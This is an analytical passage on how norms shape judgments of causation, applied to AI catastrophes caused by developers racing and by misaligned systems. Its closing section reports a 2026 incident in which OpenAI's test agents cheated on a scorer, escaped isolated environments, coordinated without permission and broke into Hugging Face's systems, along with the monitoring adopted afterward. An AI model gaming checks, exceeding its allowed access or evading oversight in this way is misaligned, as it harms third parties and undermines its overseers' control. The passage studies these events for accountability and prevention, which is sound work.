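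Most of these studies are about individuals and minor mishaps, but norms can also affect judgements about objects, as with the wires and levers. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues showed 275 people videos of balls and a paddle. Before one viewing, the researchers might say that the balls were not supposed to collide, and before another that the paddle was not supposed to block a tube. Each video stopped before a ball reached its goal, and participants chose what *would* cause it to get there. They chose an event more often when it broke the stated rule than when it broke none. Changing the rule could therefore change which event people chose as the cause, even before the outcome had happened. People might choose causes in the same way when they discuss an AI catastrophe that they fear but that has not happened.

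*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer to the scenario. In one of its studies, an AI system hacks into bank accounts, and participants rate the system, its developer and its user as causes. The analysis included 159 people, who each read one of two versions.

In one version, the developer's security tests showed that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. A user then told the system to hack bank accounts, and it did. Participants gave the user the highest causal rating, but the developer's rating was not significantly lower. In the other version, the user asked only for money, and the system hacked the accounts without being told to. The developer had not run the tests that could have revealed this risk. Participants gave the developer a slightly higher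 causal rating than the system, but the difference was not significant.

Neither version combines racing with misalignment. The developer races in one, but the system does what its user wants; in the other, the system chooses harmful means, but the developer simply fails to test it. Neither version was designed to separate frequency from rules. But the near tie in the version with the untested system suggests that people can treat a careless developer and a misbehaving system as about equally strong causes. Including the developer also lowered the ratings of the user compared with an earlier study, but had little effect on the ratings of the system. People who come to see racing as a cause may therefore still see misalignment as one.

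AI systems also seem to get lower causal ratings than people for doing the same thing. When a user asked the system for money and it decided to hack accounts, its average rating was 79.5 out of 100. When Carro and Lagnado had the system ask and a person decide to hack, the person's average was about 92. Experiments with two people may therefore overstate how strongly people will see an AI system as a cause. They may also overstate the effect of a company's habits, because the managers who stopped these tests may not have worked there when it rushed its earlier releases.

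### An experiment on the scenario itself

A direct test would use the story of the developer that stops three months of tests after two weeks. It would avoid the words "racing" and "misaligned", which already suggest that something is wrong, and would vary four facts:

- whether most other developers also stop their tests early
- whether this developer has always done so
- whether a law requires developers to finish their planned tests
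- whether hidden aims like this one turn up in one system in 200 or one in two, which nobody could have known at the time

These make 16 versions. After reading one, each participant would rate how strongly they agreed that stopping the tests caused the catastrophe, and how strongly they agreed that the system's aim caused it. They would then choose one of the two as *the* cause, or answer "both equally" or "neither".

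The table shows how the rating of racing would change if each view were correct. "Habits count" is the view that Sytsma and colleagues drew from the pen studies, and "only rules count" is the proposal in *Following the FAD*.

| Fact added to the story | Single scale of normality | Habits count | Only rules count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most other developers stop their tests early | Falls | No change | No change |
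| This developer has always done so | Falls | Rises | No change |
| A law requires the full tests | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Hidden aims are common | Rises | No change | No change |

With 100 people per version, the study would need 1,600 participants. Ratings in the computer studies typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points on the seven-point scale. If ratings varied as much here, the study could probably detect a difference of about 0.3 points between the 800 people who read about a law and the 800 who did not. A difference between just two versions would need to be about 0.8 points to be detected.

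In the most important version of the story, every developer stops its tests early, the developer involved has always done so, the law forbids it, and hidden aims are rare. How common early stopping is and how rare hidden aims are both favour misalignment as the cause, while the law favours racing. If most people still chose racing, researchers could compare their answers with answers to the same story without the law to see how many chose racing because of the law.

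## Which norm serves which purpose

Even if most people would call racing the cause, a public inquiry would still have to decide whether to adopt their judgment. People also hold a smoker more responsible for a fire because he isn't wearing a green cap, and an inquiry should not judge causes that way. It needs a reason to use one kind of norm rather than another, and that reason depends on its purpose.

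### Causes as things to change

*Cause and Norm* gives causal selection a practical purpose. Many different changes would have prevented any given accident, and nobody can consider them all. Hitchcock and Knobe think that when people pick the abnormal condition as the cause, they usually direct attention to the change most worth making. They give a separate reason for this for each kind of norm, and they don't claim that people have the purpose in mind.

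Statistical norms are useful for choosing remedies because a remedy should work more than once. If a paper was rejected because its reviewer hates the word "and", dropping the word would have saved that paper, but it wouldn't help with nearly all other reviewers.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI releases, developers raced in 900, and ten of the systems had a dangerous hidden aim. If the two conditions are independent, about nine of the ten misaligned systems were also rushed out, and nine catastrophes followed. Correcting the ten systems would have prevented all nine catastrophes. Stopping the racing would also have prevented them, but only by changing 900 releases, most of which did no harm, so misalignment looks like the better target.

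Nobody knows which ten systems to correct until someone tests them, and racing cuts the tests short. An editor likewise has to find out who the bad reviewers are before keeping papers away from them. Unless developers learn to align every system from the start, they have to test them all to find and correct the few that are misaligned.

Hitchcock and Knobe's reason for using moral norms is that a remedy should not make good things worse. The receptionist would have had a pen left if the professor had obeyed the rule and not taken one. She would also have had one if the professor had still taken a pen and the assistant, who was entitled to one, had gone without. Both remedies work, but the second is unfair to the assistant.

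This reason favours stopping the racing over letting developers race while other people pay for protection. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), which announced the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, makes a similar point: "The public should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves". But misalignment is unlike the assistant's pen, because nobody is entitled to a misaligned system and correcting one sacrifices nothing good. The moral reason therefore supports targeting racing, but it doesn't rule out targeting misalignment as well.

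Norms of proper functioning are useful because restoring a design is safer than working around a fault. In the machine with two wires, an electrician could prevent the short circuit by moving the black wire instead of the red one. But the black wire might not carry the same current, and the electrician would have to understand how the whole machine works instead of just following the plan. Electricians working on different parts would also have to consult each other.

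A trained system has no wiring plan to go back to, so misalignment is less like the misplaced red wire than it seems. A developer that retrains a system to remove one aim may give it another. The developer in the scenario does have a testing plan, which it can go back to without understanding anything new about the system. So the reason that seems to suit misalignment best supports acting on racing at least as strongly as acting on misalignment.

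Only the statistical reason can favour misalignment over racing, and only if someone can find or prevent the misaligned systems without the tests.

### Prevention and frequency

A safety regulator wants to prevent future accidents, including ones unlike the last. Frequencies matter here because they show the circumstances in which a remedy will have to work. But the regulator has to count across different kinds of accidents, and this changes the answer to whether racing or misalignment was the cause.

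Suppose the full tests would also catch three other dangerous faults, each present in a different ten of the 1,000 systems. Racing would then contribute to about 36 catastrophes, nine for each kind of fault. Finishing the tests would prevent all 36, while removing every hidden aim would prevent only nine, so racing is the better thing to change. But racing is still as common as before, so anyone who judges by rarity will blame a different fault for each kind of catastrophe and never blame racing.

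Hitchcock and Knobe's statistical reason doesn't account for this because it covers only one kind of outcome at a time. They could reply that the regulator should ask what causes AI catastrophes in general and compare AI with industries that finish their tests, which would make racing look unusual. That seems right, but the regulator has to choose the comparison, and the AI industry's habits don't determine which one to use.

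The delays caused by testing matter as well. In the example with four kinds of fault, finishing the tests would delay 900 releases to prevent 36 catastrophes, or 25 delays for each catastrophe prevented. If hidden aims were the only fault, that figure would be 100. Either number seems small if a catastrophe kills many people, but it might be too large if the worst outcome were a day of lost emails.

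Statistical norms therefore suit prevention, as long as the regulator uses frequencies to estimate how much harm each remedy would prevent. The regulator shouldn't treat a condition as harmless background just because it is common.

### Accident investigation and a moving standard

To explain a particular event, accident investigators need a standard that did not shift while the danger was growing, as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows.

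In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing. The shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris like this. But that August the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. The earlier shuttles had returned safely, and managers had begun to see the foam as a maintenance problem rather than a danger to the crew.

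The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described this pattern in a study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. Engineers and managers had grown used to damage in the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets, because flight after flight had survived it. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". When a departure from the standard does no harm, people take that as evidence that it is acceptable, and a slightly worse departure then looks normal too.

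The Columbia board judged the foam loss against the requirements. If it had judged it against what usually happened on shuttle flights, foam loss in general would have counted as normal, and the board would have had to look for something rarer, such as the size of the piece or where it struck. The board also examined how NASA was supposed to manage danger, and concluded that the agency's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Schedule pressure was part of that account. NASA had no rival to beat, so it was not racing in the sense used here, but the pressure worked in a similar way.

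Like NASA, the developer that rushed twenty releases could have come to see cutting tests short as ordinary practice after the first nineteen did no harm. An investigator would find the racing abnormal when comparing the twentieth release with the developer's written test plan, but not when comparing it with the other nineteen releases.

This is why norms of proper functioning suit investigation, as long as investigators apply them to the organisation as well as the machine. Because a company can rewrite its own plans, investigators should also look at earlier versions and ask why the company changed them.

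The records investigators collect can also bias their conclusions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes sorting the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System-related factors include dangerous material in the training data, contextual factors include malicious instructions that an agent comes across, and cognitive factors include misunderstanding what a user asked for. Investigators would determine which factors mattered by using activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools.

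Those records would help investigators find misalignment, but they might reveal little about racing. A log can show every step a system took without showing that managers stopped the tests because they feared a rival. Investigators need emails, minutes and interviews to learn that. If they have only the logs, they may name misalignment as the cause simply because they can see it.

### Legal liability and broken rules

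A court usually makes someone pay for a harm only if their conduct was both a but-for condition of the harm and its "proximate cause", meaning a cause closely enough connected to the harm to justify liability.

In the New York case *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, a shopkeeper sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy, although state law banned such sales to anyone under sixteen. The boy's mother hid the rifle. Six months later he found it and took turns with a friend shooting at a paper target on a cellar door. One shot went through the door and blinded a seven-year-old on the other side in his left eye. The court held that the illegal sale was the proximate cause of the injury, despite what other people had done since.

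Legal theorists disagree about how courts decide cases like this. Formalists think judges find the proximate cause as a matter of fact and then use that finding to decide who is liable. Realists think judges first decide who ought to pay and then call that person's conduct the cause.

A third view, which draws on the pen experiment and later studies, puts a causal judgement between two moral ones. The judge first sees that the sale was wrong. That makes the sale stand out as the cause of the injury, so the judge concludes that the shopkeeper should pay. The reasoning isn't circular, because deciding that an act broke a rule is different from deciding that someone must pay for what followed. A shopkeeper who sold an air rifle that never hurt anyone would have broken the same rule without owing any damages.

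If judges reason in this way, a rule requiring safety tests would lead them to name racing as the cause. There are also good reasons why they *should* use prescriptive norms, whether or not they do. Managers can read a rule before they act, but they may not know how many other companies are cutting their tests, so a standard based on frequency would give them poor warning. Such a standard would also leave people with no remedy when a whole trade grew careless, which was the danger in Judge Hand's tugboat case.

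Whether breaking a rule counts as the cause of a harm also depends on the rule's purpose. New York banned selling air rifles to children because children might shoot someone, so a shopkeeper who broke the ban could hardly argue that the shooting, rather than the sale, was the real cause. Rules that require safety tests exist partly because new systems may be misaligned, so managers who broke such a rule couldn't escape blame by pointing to the misalignment.

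Judges and juries still run a risk if they rely on a general sense of what is abnormal. The same experiments suggest that rarity can make something stand out as a cause. A jury told that dangerous hidden aims were almost unknown might pick misalignment as the cause, even though the managers had broken the law. A judge could reduce this risk by asking the jury whether the managers broke a rule, whether the rule was meant to prevent this sort of harm, and whether the harm would have happened anyway.

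Stapleton would prefer lawyers to ask such questions without calling the answers causation. That might be clearer, but it need not change who pays.

An economic approach could also identify the managers as the cause. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the person who caused a harm is the one who could have avoided it at the lowest cost. In the scenario, the managers already had tests that would have worked, and the victims had no way to inspect the system. Calabresi's approach might identify someone else if the tests were extremely expensive and customers could protect themselves with a cheap safeguard. *Cause and Norm* notes that its own proposal resembles Calabresi's, but says that its reasons have nothing to do with economic cost.

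### Common racing and contested morals

The main objection to statistical norms is that the more developers race, the less racing counts as a cause. Suppose one system in ten is misaligned, and frequency alone determines what is normal. By the formula from Icard and colleagues, racing has a causal strength of 0.55 if developers race in half of their releases, but only 0.19 if they race in nine tenths. Over the same change, accidents rise from 50 per 1,000 releases to 90. If liability followed causal strength, each developer that joined the race would reduce the others' liability.

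The best reply is that the fault lies in the choice of comparison group. The engineer and the regulator both judged what was normal by how common it was, but the engineer compared AI developers only with one another and found racing normal, while the regulator compared them with drug companies and did not.

This is a good reply for a regulator, which can choose the comparison most relevant to what it can change. It is less helpful in court, where each side will choose the reference class that suits it and the judge will need some other standard to decide between them.

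The main objection to prescriptive norms is that they turn moral disagreement into disagreement about causes. If one member of an inquiry approves of racing and another condemns it, they may name different causes, and the public may mistake their moral disagreement for a factual one.

However, people can often agree about which rule was in force even if they disagree about whether it was a good one. A driver who thinks a speed limit is too low can still admit to breaking it. Both members of the inquiry could agree that racing was the cause *as judged by the law that required the tests*, even if one of them kept campaigning to repeal it.

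This works only if there is a reasonably clear rule. If no rule covered the tests, the inquiry's members would again be arguing about what the rule should have been, though they would at least know that this was what they disagreed about.

For AI, the objection to statistical norms is the more serious of the two. Competition tends to make racing more common, so a norm based on the industry's habits would excuse racing most readily when it was doing the most harm. Moral disagreement can make an inquiry slow and heated, but it doesn't inherently get worse as the danger grows.

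### What a named cause tells the listener

People who name a cause also give their listeners an idea of what is normal. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, found that when people knew how an outcome depended on its causes, they used a speaker's explanation to infer how normal the named cause was. In a second experiment, people knew how normal the cause was and inferred from the explanation how the outcome depended on it. The results held for both statistical and prescriptive norms.

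*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) formally models such conversations. In the model, the listener is initially uncertain about the world and considers why a sensible speaker would have chosen one explanation over another.

A small example with invented figures shows how much a listener can learn. A newspaper reader knows that a catastrophe needed both racing and misalignment, but has no idea whether developers usually race, and so gives each possibility a 50 per cent chance. The reader thinks that an expert would name racing as the cause 80 per cent of the time if racing were unusual, but only 20 per cent of the time if it were usual. The expert names racing. The chance that racing is unusual is now

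(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

so the reader has gone from having no idea to being fairly confident, although the expert never mentioned how often developers race.

The reader may also mistake which norm the expert used. If the expert named racing because it broke the law, even though every developer races, the reader would think that one reckless company had done something exceptional, and might see no need to regulate the others. An expert who named misalignment because it was rare could mislead the reader into thinking that the managers had followed the rules.

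An inquiry can avoid both mistakes by saying which norm it used. "Racing was the cause, because the law required these tests, and most developers cut them short" is clumsy but hard to misunderstand. The inquiry should also say whether the catastrophe needed both racing and misalignment. When either would have been enough, people tend to pick the more normal one as the cause, so a listener who is wrong about whether both were needed could draw the opposite conclusion about what was normal.

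One reason to name a single cause is that it can teach people something about how a system works. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants tried to work out the rule that determined the outcomes of random draws from urns. Those who were told which draws people would select as causes came closer to the rule than those who saw only the outcomes or those who received other information about which draws were causally relevant. But a draw from an urn breaks no moral rule, so the experiment doesn't show how well this works when the speaker is angry with someone.

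### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test because several parties have explained the same event. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack when its AI agents escaped their isolated test environments, communicated without permission, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day.

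Here are the main explanations:

| Who gave it | What it points to | Kind of norm it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | The agents' attempts to cheat on the test | Proper functioning of the AI system |
| OpenAI's report | Misaligned behaviour, missing safeguards and a slow response to warnings | Proper functioning of the system and the company |
| California's lawsuit | Knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Prescriptive |
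| OpenAI's spokesman, in reply | A problem that every major AI lab has found | Statistical |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, studied what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce answers by cheating and wanted to make the scorer accept them. Early news reports had said that the agents were after the test answers. About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and 700 joined the attack.

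This explanation concerns only misalignment, partly because of what OpenAI asked the investigators to examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI left out how well the company's safeguards worked. The focus on misalignment therefore doesn't show that the investigators thought the safeguards were unimportant.

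According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had called for wider investigations that would also cover which safeguards were active, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned changes would address the root causes. The study it carried out was narrower, more like an inquiry into the Columbia shuttle disaster that examined the foam that hit the wing but not NASA as an organisation.

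OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers both the agents and the company. It lists four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from other agents. It also says that the company had not applied its product safeguards to these tests. An internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the warning did not lead to an early enough response.

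The report gives some evidence about what would have happened with the missing safeguards in place. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. So the absence of these safeguards may well have been a but-for condition, although an alert helps only if someone acts on it in time. Both estimates are OpenAI's own, and METR and Redwood's study did not check them.

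The difficulty of the test may have mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents might have cheated less if the test had given them a clear way to give up. Omitting that option would be a third possible cause, and a developer could make this mistake without racing.

For prevention, better monitoring looks more valuable than fixing any one kind of misbehaviour, because it could catch several kinds. OpenAI says that future incidents may not resemble this one. It now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and tests that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. Both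 steps make sense for prevention, and neither requires anyone to decide which condition was *the* cause.

California's lawsuit relies on what OpenAI ought to have done. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta calling the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts "rapid model development over safety". According to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI is a "public nuisance" under state law because its conduct could endanger the public and critical infrastructure, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. Since these remedies target the company's conduct, it is natural for the state to name that conduct as the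 cause.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing.

The reply has some force as a complaint about fairness, since a state that sues one company for a common problem should be able to explain why it chose that one. But the reply helps California as an explanation of the break-in. If misaligned behaviour is common in such tests, the abnormal condition is the failure to prepare for it, as with a drought in a country that often has them. Bonta's statement that this was "only one of 80 known incidents" also makes the misalignment look less unusual and strengthens the case for better safeguards.

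None of this yet shows that *racing* caused the break-in. Bonta's remark about rapid development suggests hurry, but not fear of a rival. OpenAI says it reduced the safeguards to find out what its models could do. To show that racing was a but-for condition, California would need evidence, such as emails from managers, that OpenAI would have used the missing safeguards had it not been worried about competitors.
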